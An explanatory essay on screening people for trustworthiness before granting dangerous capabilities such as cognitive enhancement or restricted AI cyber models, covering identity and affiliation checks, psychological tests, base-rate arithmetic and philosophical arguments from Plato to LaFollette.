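# Testing People's Trustworthiness to Decide Who Gets Powerful Enhancement or AI Capabilities

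## What a trustworthiness screen does and what it can test

Trustworthiness screening means trying to judge, before giving someone a dangerous capability, whether they will misuse it. A screen is any procedure for deciding which applicants get access. For decades, governments have screened people who handle state secrets, and some researchers and companies now apply the same idea to technologies that could let one person do great harm.

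In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has developed a strong cognitive enhancement, meaning a drug, device or genetic change that raises a healthy person's mental abilities, but it can treat only a handful of people and has to choose them. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, explain that people of extraordinary intelligence would probably be overrepresented in positions of enormous influence, so a sadist or would-be tyrant chosen for treatment could do far more damage than they could today. They have the same worry about the first brain emulations, which are copies of a particular person's brain running on a computer.

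Companies already make the other decision. Some AI models can find and exploit flaws in software, which could help a hospital repair its network or a criminal shut it down. Anthropic screens applicants for this kind of use through its *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026. Individuals show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe the security work they do. Organisations also give their legal name, address and business registration number, and those that want the model for offensive testing must document their testers' skill. These requirements are sensible, but they provide very little direct evidence of what an applicant will do with the model.

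### Trustworthiness and its stand-ins

Trustworthiness here means the disposition to use entrusted power as agreed and without serious harm to others, even when unobserved. It is a trait of the person who receives the power, while trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, is an attitude of the person who hands it over. A selection panel can easily place great trust in someone who is untrustworthy.

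The same entry describes trust as usually a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. So it makes little sense to certify someone as trustworthy in general. A nurse who would never steal from a patient might still give a friend the login to a restricted AI model, so a screen has to test whether someone can be trusted with the particular power on offer.

Philosophers disagree about whether a trustworthy person also needs the right motive. On some accounts any motive will do, provided it lasts. Russell Hardin ties trustworthiness to a person's own interest in keeping up the relationship, while Annette Baier ties it to goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Hardin's account, a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that they will stay and he can go on fantasising about them. He is reliable, but few would call him trustworthy. Motive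 matters for access decisions because someone who behaves well out of self-interest may lose the reason to do so once a new capability means they no longer need other people's good opinion. Their record of past conduct looks the same as that of someone who behaves well out of concern for others.

Since nobody can observe a disposition directly, screens often measure something nearby. Four stand-ins are common: identity, competence, institutional affiliation and stated purpose.

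Verifying someone's identity does not show what they will do, but it is still useful. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a scheme for AI protein-design tools, modelled on the know-your-customer checks banks use to verify their clients' identities. They point out that without verified identities, monitoring cannot trace misuse to a person. Having a name on file may also deter some people, but this depends on fear of consequences, so it is least likely to stop an applicant who does not expect to be caught or does not care.

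Competence is an odder stand-in for trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it beside willingness as a condition of trustworthiness, and in daily life that is right, since nobody should trust a willing but incompetent plumber. But where the danger is deliberate misuse, skill makes a bad applicant more dangerous. A certificate in breaking into computer systems shows that its holder can use a powerful hacking model competently, which includes being able to do real damage with it.

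Screening by affiliation relies on an institution to judge the applicant. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, a researcher applies through a university, hospital or company, which confirms the person's role and vouches for the project. Employers know more about their staff than a software company can learn from a form, but it is doubtful that they know how trustworthy their staff are, since hiring committees mostly look for ability. The method also disadvantages people outside established institutions. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

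Stated purpose, the last of the four, is the easiest to invent. To police the use of advanced AI chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers of computing power compare a customer's declared use and line of business with official records, then attest to the American export-control agency that they are consistent. It concedes that a shell company can defeat the comparison, and treats the check as one layer of enforcement that would do little against the most determined adversaries. OpenAI collects identification and a professional use case on its application form for restricted cyber models, *Request Daybreak Access*, but states there that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

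Institutions keep using these stand-ins for trustworthiness because a clerk can check them, for example by confirming that an identity card is genuine or a company is registered. Feldman and colleagues want initial screening to rely on sanctions lists, lists of terrorist organisations and convictions under biological weapons laws. They prefer such lists to subjective judgements of trustworthiness, though they leave institutions some discretion beyond them. This preference is reasonable, but it means that much of what is called trusted access (an arrangement that gives verified users AI capabilities blocked for everyone else) involves no direct test of trustworthiness.

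### Kinds of screen

Procedures that do try to get at the disposition differ mainly in where they look for evidence.

A background check examines an applicant's past through criminal and employment records and accounts from people who know the applicant. For an American top-secret clearance, as Althaus and Baumann describe it, investigators interview spouses and former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours at length, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes add a polygraph. This can uncover a great deal, but it cannot uncover a wish that the applicant has never had the means to act on, and most people have never had the means to do anything catastrophic.

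In a questionnaire, applicants describe themselves, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. Psychologists use such questionnaires to measure the dark traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Applicants can fake, which means answering or behaving in a test so as to look more trustworthy than they are. Althaus and Baumann think that a clever and malevolent person can pass both questionnaires and interviews simply by lying, and one of their main proposals is to develop measures that resist manipulation.

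An interviewer can at least follow up on an evasive answer. References are harder to fake than interview answers because they come from other people, although a manipulative applicant may have charmed former colleagues for years or may bribe them.

Behavioural tests record what applicants do, rather than what they say, in a situation where they could cheat, take more than their share or hurt someone. Ideally, the applicants don't know what is being studied. Althaus and Baumann report, from what they call a cursory reading, that the few existing performance-based personality tests of this kind seem to have low validity. Another problem is that applicants who hope to receive something of enormous value have every reason to resist a small temptation.

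Physiological tests measure bodily responses. A polygraph tracks pulse and sweating, while other tests record electrical activity in the brain or use a scanner to measure blood flow. Althaus and Baumann suggest that a scan might one day detect pleasure, or the absence of distress, at the sight of others in pain, and that this would be hard to fake. They add that developing such a test would probably require substantial scientific progress.

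Monitoring begins after people get access and examines what they do with the capability. Repeated or automatic checks at this stage are usually called continuous vetting. Feldman and colleagues give the example of two researchers who each use a protein-design tool to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. One has declared a project on influenza vaccines, so a reviewer looks at the flag and lets the work continue. The other claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes, and the mismatch leads to a closer investigation. A stated purpose becomes useful at this stage because reviewers can compare it with what the person does.

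How much a screen must establish beforehand depends a good deal on what its operator can still do afterwards. Monitoring is partly a substitute for trust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the more closely one person watches and constrains another, the less there is left to trust them with. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may be content to rely on monitoring, because it can cut off a misuser within minutes. The laboratory with the cognitive enhancement could hardly take back a genetic change, and a developer has the same problem with a model that users download. Carter and Butchello accordingly set a higher bar for handing over a complete biological model than for letting people query it on the host's computers. For the tools they consider riskiest, a person who only sends queries needs a legitimate reason for access, while a person who takes the whole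 model must have a specific project that requires it.

### Screening out and selecting in

A screen can aim to exclude dangerous people or to identify a few who deserve unusual confidence. Astronaut selection separates these two aims more clearly than most fields do.

NASA set psychological requirements for astronauts in 1958, but *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts* (Holland, 2000) reports that for many years the process consisted of psychiatric screening for mental disorder. The agency later adopted two phases, which specialists call "select-out" (a medical search for disqualifying conditions) and "select-in" (an assessment of who is suited to the work). The presentation *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability* stresses that the two phases have different purposes, collect different kinds of information, and raise different legal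 and ethical issues.

*Results of the psychiatric, select-out evaluation of US astronaut applications* (Faulk, Santy and colleagues, 1992) reports on structured psychiatric interviews with 106 applicants who had already passed an initial screening. Nine of them, or 8.5 percent, met the criteria for some diagnosis, and two of the disorders found were disqualifying. Because people who badly want to fly will hide symptoms, the researchers also counted near-diagnoses, where an applicant met at least half the criteria, and took these as a sign that interviewers had overcome applicants' reluctance to disclose. This is fair evidence that applicants admitted to some symptoms, but it doesn't show how much they concealed.

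Passing such an interview means only that the examiner found nothing wrong. That may be enough when access is open by default and the screener needs grounds to refuse, as with the exclusion lists of Feldman and colleagues. When places are few, the applicant has to give grounds for being accepted. The enhancement laboratory could turn away dozens of decent people and still fill its places, so it can reject applicants on faint suspicion. An AI developer that rejected security professionals so freely would leave hospitals and power companies without the tools to defend themselves. Choosing whom to admit, rather than whom to exclude, also brings considerations other than safety into the decision. OpenAI, for instance, weighs how far an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is a good reason to give someone access but is not evidence of whether they will abuse it.

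### How to describe a screen's errors

Any real screen makes two kinds of mistakes. Suppose 100 people apply for access and 10 of them would misuse it.

| | Flagged by the screen | Passed by the screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would misuse the capability | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of applicants who would misuse the capability, here 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of would-be misusers whom the screen flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The 2 it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of harmless applicants whom the screen passes, here 72 out of 90, also 80 percent. The 18 harmless applicants it flags are false positives.

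Positive predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who are would-be misusers. The screen has flagged 26 people, and 8 of them are would-be misusers, so the value is about 31 percent. The screen's sensitivity, which is the share of would-be misusers it flags, is 80 percent. Readers often expect the positive predictive value to be 80 percent too, because the screen seems to be "80 percent accurate". The gap between the two figures widens as misusers become rarer, and a real pool would probably contain far fewer than one in ten.

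These measures all describe a yes-or-no verdict, but most tests produce a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off at which it becomes alarming. With a stricter cut-off, the screen in the example might catch 9 of the 10 misusers and flag 40 harmless people, though the test itself would be no better or worse. To describe a test apart from any cut-off, psychologists use a validity coefficient, the correlation between the score and the later behaviour it is meant to predict. At 0 the score is no guide to the behaviour, and at 1 the score predicts it perfectly. In hiring, as *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* explains, the later behaviour is job performance, and psychologists have spent about a century studying how well various selection methods predict it.

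### Validation on substitutes

To fill in the table above for its own screen, a laboratory or AI developer would need to know what every applicant went on to do, and it almost never can. An employer, by comparison, can find out within a year or two whether its new staff are any good. Catastrophic misuse is rare, so a researcher might follow thousands of people without seeing a single case. It can also happen decades after the test, and the people responsible may conceal it. Some of the screen's errors can't be observed at all, because the people it rejects never receive the capability and nobody learns which of them would have used it well.

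Researchers validate tests on conduct that is common and soon observed, such as petty theft at work or cheating for small sums in a laboratory game. The resulting validity coefficient measures how well the test predicts that conduct. Using it to predict whether someone would release a pathogen or attack a power grid requires assuming that the same disposition lies behind these acts and the minor ones.

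The assumption has some support. The dark traits overlap considerably, and Althaus and Baumann cite research that finds a common factor underlying them, much as a general factor of intelligence underlies performance on different mental tests. If that is right, a person who callously takes advantage of others in small matters is somewhat more likely to do so in large ones.

But Althaus and Baumann give a strong reason to doubt that the people in existing studies resemble those it is most important for a screen to catch. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy comes from prisoners and diagnosed patients, whose behaviour got them into trouble. Psychopathic people with good self-control have no reason to see a therapist and mostly avoid conviction. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most common measures, has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness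 and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann argue that someone high on the first and low on the second can plan and wait, and so is probably more dangerous than someone high on both. The claim has to be partly conjecture, because people who escape detection do not appear in samples.

Petty theft is a particularly poor substitute because impulsiveness plausibly makes people more likely to steal but less able to carry out a plan that takes years. A test could therefore predict theft largely by detecting a trait that the most dangerous applicants lack. Brain measures have the same problem. A researcher who wants to train a scanner to recognise malevolence needs known examples, and these are again the people who were caught or diagnosed.

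## The philosophical arguments for and against choosing whom to empower

The problem of testing people on small temptations before handing them a large one is at least as old as Plato. In his *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates designs an ideal city whose rulers hold almost unlimited power. He wants to choose them from the city's guardians, and to pick only those who will hold all their lives to the conviction that they must do what is best for the city (412–414). He thinks people lose such convictions against their will, through forgetting, clever argument, pain, or the spell of pleasure or fear.

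So Socrates prescribes trials for all of this. From childhood, the candidates get tasks in which they could easily forget their purpose or be deceived. They go through hard labour, pain and contests. The city's founders also take them into frightening situations and then among pleasures, and watch how they react, just as a trainer leads a colt into noise and commotion to see if it shies. Only those who pass every trial as children, youths and adults may rule.

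This screening programme has many strengths. The trials test how candidates behave rather than what they say, and they last for decades. Later in the dialogue Socrates adds fifteen years in lesser offices, so that candidates have handled some power before they rule. He also bars the guardians from owning land, gold or silver and has them eat together like soldiers in a camp, which leaves a corrupt guardian with less to gain. One weakness is that the candidates could presumably work out that they were being watched.

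Earlier in the *Republic*, another speaker, Glaucon, asks what people would do if nobody could see them. He tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inward. The shepherd goes to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would end up behaving the same way. He doesn't believe this but wants to hear Socrates refute it. He also describes a man so thoroughly unjust that he has a spotless reputation for justice, which means that any selection panel relying on references would choose him.

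Socrates replies that injustice ruins the soul of the person who commits it, so a wise person would act justly even with the ring on. If he is right, a selection panel would still have to find out which applicants are wise in this sense. Some of the capabilities at issue today work a little like the ring. An AI model that can break into computer networks could also help its user hide the traces, and a far more intelligent person would presumably be harder to catch. But applicants are tested before they have these capabilities, when behaving well is still prudent.

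### The corrupt minority

The modern argument for keeping powerful capabilities away from some people owes a lot to *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2008 paper by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects their conclusion but sets out the main steps clearly:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to bring about an equally great benefit.
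2. Scientific progress increasingly allows small groups, or even single people, to harm millions, for example with nuclear or biological weapons, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want this, a huge population is bound to contain some of them.

The most disputable claim is that harming is easier than benefiting. Carter and Gordon report in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that Harris gives the eradication of smallpox as a counterexample. The example is fair, but eradication took a great many health workers many years, and the argument needs only the narrower claim that a few people can do far more harm than another few can repair. Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply to Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human beings already have the means to wipe out life on Earth. A few states had this power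 in the middle of the last century, and Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire it in this one.

The last step depends more on the size of the population than on how wicked people are. If one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They would not support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future without accompanying research into moral enhancement. They want to shrink the corrupt minority by improving people in general, and they don't propose screening anyone. Since a few hundred destructive people are enough to cause a catastrophe, the treatment would have to reach nearly everyone.

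Someone who accepts the three steps but doubts that such a treatment will arrive in time has an obvious alternative, which is to limit who gets the cognitive enhancement. Simply treating fewer people helps a great deal. With one would-be destroyer per million, enhancing 100 million people at random would empower about 100 of them. Enhancing 50 people at random would carry a chance of about 1 in 20,000 of including even one, and a screen that caught half of all would-be destroyers would improve this to about 1 in 40,000. Most of the gain comes from the small number of places. (The real odds would be worse, since people who want to destroy the world would be unusually keen to apply.)

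In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese (2022) propose restricting access in roughly this way. At first, only researchers trying to develop safe moral enhancements would get the new cognitive ones. Once they succeeded, anyone who had first voluntarily taken the moral enhancement could have cognitive enhancement too. To the objection that one of the first researchers might be evil, Gordon and Ragonese reply that people bent on mass destruction are much rarer in a small, carefully selected group than in the whole population. They also want "significant psychological profiling" to screen out candidates who are deeply dangerous, but not those who are merely flawed. They call the remaining probability of an evil researcher negligible, but they leave the choice of measures to psychologists and give no evidence that any existing measure could make that distinction.

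Another difficulty with restricting access is that the dangerous people may not be the ones who receive the enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese mostly picture an enhanced villain. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, describes the threat as coming from the accelerated science that enhancement produces, which the corrupt minority can then exploit. On her account, the villain needs no enhancement. Decent enhanced biologists could publish a method that a stranger turns into a weapon. The laboratory would then have to control what its recipients publish as well as who they are, and controlling publication may well be harder.

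### Whether the danger justifies holding back

Fenton replies that Persson and Savulescu overstate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits. Moral enhancement would require major scientific advances that cognitive enhancement might produce, so holding back cognitive enhancement could deprive humanity of the remedy they recommend. Harris worries more about the people who would die of diseases that enhanced researchers might have cured. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, he regards cognitive enhancement as our best chance of defending ourselves against disaster.

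These are good arguments against a ban, but they are weaker against screening, because enhancing a hundred well-chosen scientists would still bring some of the benefits. The share of the benefits it would bring depends on whether discoveries come from a few exceptional people or from a general rise in ability, which nobody knows.

Carter and Gordon reject a more basic assumption, that cognitive enhancement can be pursued without involving morality. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who has memorised many sports statistics but manages his relationships and everyday decisions badly. He lacks wisdom, and nearly everyone who writes about wisdom holds that a wicked person can't have it. Carter and Gordon also think that moral enhancement involves cognitive enhancement. Gratitude, compassion and anger at injustice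 involve judgements about what happened and who did it, so nobody could improve these emotions without improving some thinking.

If Carter and Gordon are right, cognitive enhancement in the full sense would make people safer, and there would be less reason to screen the recipients. But their argument is about what should count as enhancement. Whatever philosophers call the laboratory's drug for sharpening memory or concentration, Derek could take it and learn more statistics, and a poisoner could take it too. Carter and Gordon themselves reject as obviously implausible the view that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement. More usefully, they suggest asking of each enhancement which trait it improves, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it raises the risk of destructive technology. A laboratory could ask the same questions to decide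 which of its treatments require screening at all.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, considers whether harm to others gives governments a conclusive reason against treating enhancement as a legitimate activity, meaning a reason so obviously decisive that nobody has to weigh it against the benefits. He describes five ways in which enhanced people might harm others. They might use their abilities to do deliberate harm, outcompete everyone else, or put pressure on others to take the treatment too. They might also lose their sympathy for people now very unlike them, or acquire a right to exclude the unenhanced from political life, much as adults now exclude children.

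Screening for trustworthiness would address only some of the problems on this list. It could keep out some people who mean harm, but it could do nothing about competition, because kind people with enhanced abilities would still take jobs that others wanted. Restricting access might even make competition more unfair by creating a small enhanced elite. The loss of sympathy would also make the screening less reliable, because if the treatment weakens people's concern for others, their character will be slightly different from when they were tested.

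Douglas concludes that none of these harms is decisive. One could argue otherwise by appealing to a strong precautionary principle, under which governments must reject any policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its benefits. But prohibiting enhancement also carries serious risks, such as failing to solve climate change in time or driving people to unsafe underground treatments. Applied consistently, the principle would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

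An objection based on justice has a similar problem, because some enhancements might prevent or repair injustice. Douglas imagines a government that offers a learning drug and intensive classes to adults whom an earlier racist government had shut out of education. Governments would therefore have to weigh each enhancement separately, and Douglas accepts that they might permit enhancement in general while prohibiting particular kinds. By the same reasoning, they might permit a treatment for some people and refuse it to others, but they would have to explain how the refusals prevent more harm than they cause.

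### A test that nobody can game

That account requires a test that works, such as the "manipulation-proof measures of malevolence" that Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop. They put little faith in intuition as a substitute. Truman came away from dealing with Stalin with the impression that he would stand by his agreements, and Churchill remarked that poor Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin. (Some of these statements, they admit, may have been diplomacy.)

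Althaus and Baumann also argue that a test could make a person's malevolence common knowledge. Many people suspected that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent. But an accuser without objective evidence sounds like a slanderer and risks reprisals, so even a majority who privately agree may do nothing. If everyone trusted a valid test, they would all know who was malevolent, and know that the others knew. This is an advantage over private judgement, but it depends entirely on the public trusting whoever runs the test.

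Althaus and Baumann have several uses for screening in mind, and the case for it is stronger in some than in others. The most familiar use is screening political leaders and chief executives. Althaus and Baumann compare the test to a security clearance, and think it would be valuable even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it. It is hard to see who could impose it on elected leaders. Parties may gain from a ruthless candidate, and Althaus and Baumann mention the frightening possibility that some voters want their leaders to be at least moderately malevolent.

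The case for choosing whom to empower is stronger for the first brain emulations. In a scenario that Althaus and Baumann take from the economist Robin Hanson, emulations have a large competitive advantage over biological people and come to shape the economy and politics. A laboratory would choose a few originals at one moment, before any of them had much power. It would also have strong reason to choose carefully, since it might copy one badly chosen person many times. But Althaus and Baumann warn that competition among emulations could later bring malevolence back.

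Althaus and Baumann would also screen for malevolent traits in the people who guide the training of advanced AI, since some plans for making AI safe rely on human feedback to shape increasingly capable systems. Such screening seems sensible, but it may achieve less than it appears to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for many years about the dangers of advanced AI, criticised one plan that relies on this feedback in 2018. He argued that if many good people each operate one small part of a machine, and none of them understands what the whole machine is doing, their goodness doesn't carry over to its behaviour. Screening would exclude sadists, but the well-meaning people who remained might still produce something terrible.

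With genetic enhancement, there is no applicant to test. Althaus and Baumann suggest that if parents or clinics are going to select embryos anyway, they could avoid those with extreme genetic scores for dark traits, say above the 99th percentile. By the figures they cite, genes account for about 30 to 50 percent of the variation in adult personality, so even a perfect genetic score would leave half or more of it unexplained. They think it is too early to advocate this kind of selection publicly.

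Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that screening for malevolence could go wrong in several ways. A government might falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, and officials have a long history of misusing psychiatric labels. A regime might select embryos against every form of rebelliousness under the name of "antisocial tendencies". Testing for malevolence might make personality testing normal everywhere. The tests would judge people by innate traits they can't change, or by their brain scans, rather than by their actions. Any imperfect measure would also produce false positives and false negatives.

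They still think the research is promising because its potential benefits are so large. That bet is defensible for brain emulations, where a laboratory could use the test on a few volunteers. Testing political leaders looks much harder to defend, because a government that controls the test can use it to decide who its rivals are.

### Power in the hands of people one knows

Some people feel that they already know whom to trust. In the same 2018 discussion, Yudkowsky called two fellow researchers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, "reasonably aligned". He said he was "pretty much okay" with somebody giving them the keys to the universe and expecting them to hand the keys back later.

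It was a passing remark, and it would be unfair to treat it as a policy. Still, many people could probably name someone they would trust in this way. Their judgement can draw on years of watching how a person argues, admits mistakes and treats people who can do nothing for them, which is more than any questionnaire records. But people disagree about whom to trust, and some trusted Stalin in this way.

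Some readers found Yudkowsky's remark obvious, while others replied that absolute power corrupts absolutely. If power only reveals what people are already like, a good enough test could detect it in advance, but if power changes people, even a perfect test of an applicant's present character would not show what they would be like afterward. Experiments offer some evidence on whether power changes people, though they give participants only a little power.

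Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, but they think character still matters. They point to rulers who inherited or won autocratic power and used it comparatively well, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain. These examples show that corruption isn't inevitable, but a laboratory can't use them to estimate how often it will happen. Gorbachev also had nothing close to unlimited power.

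### The case for open access

Others doubt that anyone could or should restrict access. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) examines whether human intelligence amplification ("HIA"), with large gains of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, would raise or lower the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity. Benson-Tilsen rules out the easy defense of amplification, which supposes that only morally good people receive it. He writes that restricting access seems "largely infeasible" and ethically very fraught.

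His first reason is that someone who finds an effective method has a strong moral reason to share it, though not necessarily immediately. His second is that a member of society in good standing doesn't withhold such a method, because doing so would justifiably cause a great deal of conflict. That conflict is largely why he expects selection to fail in practice. He also thinks the most likely method is reprogenetics, which means influencing the genes of future children. Companies already screen embryos so that parents can reduce their children's risk of disease. He argues that society has a strong interest in equal access to a technology with so many uses, at least once the expensive early stages are over.

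This argument is convincing for reprogenetics. Parents would find it very hard to accept that they may use the technology to prevent heart disease but are not trustworthy enough to use it to make their child more intelligent. The screen would also test the parents rather than the child who is enhanced, and the parents' trustworthiness is weak evidence of how their child will turn out.

The argument is less persuasive for a treatment that only a handful of adults can have. Somebody has to choose who gets it, and the alternatives to choosing by character aren't neutral. An auction, for instance, would select for wealth. AI companies already restrict their models, so the argument doesn't show that they can't. The political objection may still apply to them if a restricted model becomes something people need to compete.

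### LaFollette's licence for parents

Philosophers have argued for decades about screening parents, and their dispute is a useful test case for when an imperfect prediction may justify refusing someone a liberty. In *Licensing Parents* (1980), Hugh LaFollette proposed that the state should require a licence to raise children. In his view, widely accepted licences, such as those for driving or practising medicine, are justified because the activity can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and a moderately reliable procedure can determine who has that competence. Parents can do terrible harm and raising a child takes competence, so the case for licensing them depends largely on whether there is a reliable enough procedure. LaFollette wanted the procedure only to exclude very bad parents, those who would abuse or neglect their children, rather than to identify good ones. He also pointed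 out that adoption agencies already vet applicants.

Any test for licensing parents would refuse some people who would have been good parents. LaFollette answered that existing licences do the same. Some people who fail the bar exam would have made decent lawyers, but nobody concludes that everyone should be free to practise law.

This argument is better than its conclusion makes it sound, but the comparison with driving has serious weaknesses. An examiner can watch a learner drive, but a licensing board would have to predict how childless applicants would raise a child. A refusal also does far more harm. A learner who fails can travel another way and retake the test next month, while a person barred from raising children loses something that many people regard as the centre of their lives. Gentler measures, such as home visits and help for struggling families, may also protect children.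 Jurgen De Wispelaere and Daniel Weinstock argued in 2012 that LaFollette had not made a convincing case for licensing as the best way to promote children's welfare.

These objections are stronger for some powerful capabilities than for others. A security researcher who is refused a restricted AI model loses a useful tool, but she still has the ordinary version and can apply again. Refusing her on fairly weak evidence may be acceptable, although the developer could also take the gentler option of monitoring her use. Refusing someone a cognitive enhancement does them little harm while almost nobody has it. If most of their colleagues have had the treatment, a refusal could shut them out of their profession, and it would start to resemble refusing someone permission to have a child.

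Forecasting who will misuse these capabilities is harder than forecasting who will be a bad parent. The harm LaFollette pointed to is common enough for researchers to compare families where it occurred with families where it didn't.

LaFollette's remaining argument is that the interests of innocent people can justify refusing someone who has done nothing wrong, if the possible harm is grave enough and falls on others who never agreed to the risk. He still requires the test to be "moderately reliable", which needs a definite limit on how many harmless applicants it turns away for each dangerous one it stops. If no available test can meet a reasonable standard, his own conditions rule out the licence.

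### Who tests the testers

Whoever runs the test also has power. An official who decides which people become geniuses can sell places, favour friends and reject enemies. In the *Republic*, when Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk, Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guardian (403). But if the testers need testing, then so do the people who test them, and the first testers must be people whom nobody has vetted.

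*Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (Andersson, 2014) raises a related difficulty for Persson and Savulescu, that the moral deficiency that makes us need enhancement also hinders it. The same worry applies to Althaus and Baumann's hope for a trusted public measure of malevolence. In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, for example, Stalin's appointees would have administered such a measure.

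The best answer is that the chain can begin with an arrangement that works tolerably well even when some of the testers are corrupt, so it doesn't need to begin with a person of proven virtue. This is an old idea in politics, and Althaus and Baumann mention checks and balances and the separation of powers as existing ways of keeping power from the wrong people. Testers also need less trust than the people they test, because a corrupt tester can admit the wrong applicant but can't use the capability as long as testers never receive it themselves.

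A panel of testers can be much more trustworthy than its members, and its voting rule determines whether it errs towards letting dangerous people in or keeping harmless people out. Suppose each tester has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, and a corrupt tester will admit an accomplice and reject an enemy. With a single tester, each abuse has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. If three independent testers must all agree to admit someone, an accomplice gets in only when all three are corrupt, which has a 0.1 percent chance. But any one corrupt tester can shut out an enemy, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 27 percent. If the three decide by majority vote, each abuse has a 2.8 percent chance of succeeding.

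The calculation holds only if the testers are independent, which they wouldn't be if one minister appointed all three. Choosing the testers by lot would help. Althaus and Baumann observe that when a government fills positions at random, the people in power are exactly as likely to be malevolent as the general population. A lottery also stops the regress, because nobody has to vet anyone to hold one, and it gives ambitious people no way to campaign for the job.

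Passing a test does not guarantee that a person will use power well. Checks and balances work because no member of the system can overpower all the others, but a person with a great enough enhancement, or an emulation that can copy itself, might be able to. A panel that grants people access to an AI model can correct its mistakes by withdrawing that access. If Christiano and Shulman were given control of the universe, they might well give it back, but nobody could force them to.

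## How rare misusers limit what any screen can do

LaFollette would allow a licence only if the test behind it were moderately reliable. But a test that looks very reliable can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because so few applicants are dangerous.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply to use a restricted AI model and that 10 of them would misuse it. The developer's screen has a sensitivity of 90 percent, so it flags 9 of the 10 would-be misusers. Its specificity is 95 percent, so it also flags 5 percent of the 999,990 harmless applicants, or about 50,000 people. The screen admits one misuser and about 950,000 harmless people.

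So a flagged applicant has a 9 in 50,009 chance of being a misuser, or about 1 in 5,600. The same counting works for any screen. The share of all applicants who are misusers and get flagged is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share who are harmless and get flagged is (1 − base rate) times (1 − specificity). Positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

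For the developer's screen, this is (0.00001 × 0.9) / [(0.00001 × 0.9) + (0.99999 × 0.05)], or 0.018 percent. The formula applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Vrieze derives it the same way for psychiatric diagnosis in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even a screen that caught all 10 misusers would have a positive predictive value of 0.02 percent. For half of the flagged applicants to be misusers, the screen could flag only about 9 harmless people in the million, which would require a specificity of 99.9991 percent.

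Before screening, an applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a misuser. A flag makes that 18 times as likely, but the chance is still only about 1 in 5,600. Passing lowers it to about 1 in 950,000.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The screen classifies about 95 percent of applicants correctly, while a developer that admitted everyone without any test would be right about 99.999 percent of them. In 1955 the psychologists Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on psychological tests virtually never gave base rates, so readers couldn't tell whether a test did better than going by the base rate alone. (The comparison is a little unfair to the screen, because it treats admitting a misuser as no worse than refusing a harmless person.)

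Nobody knows what share of applicants for a restricted AI model or an enhancement would misuse it, but 1 in 100,000 is not an absurd guess. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US government, mentions one major spy caught in the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Other spies may have gone uncaught, and a dangerous capability may attract worse people than the FBI does. But even if 1 applicant in 1,000 were a misuser, only about 1 in 57 flagged applicants would be one.

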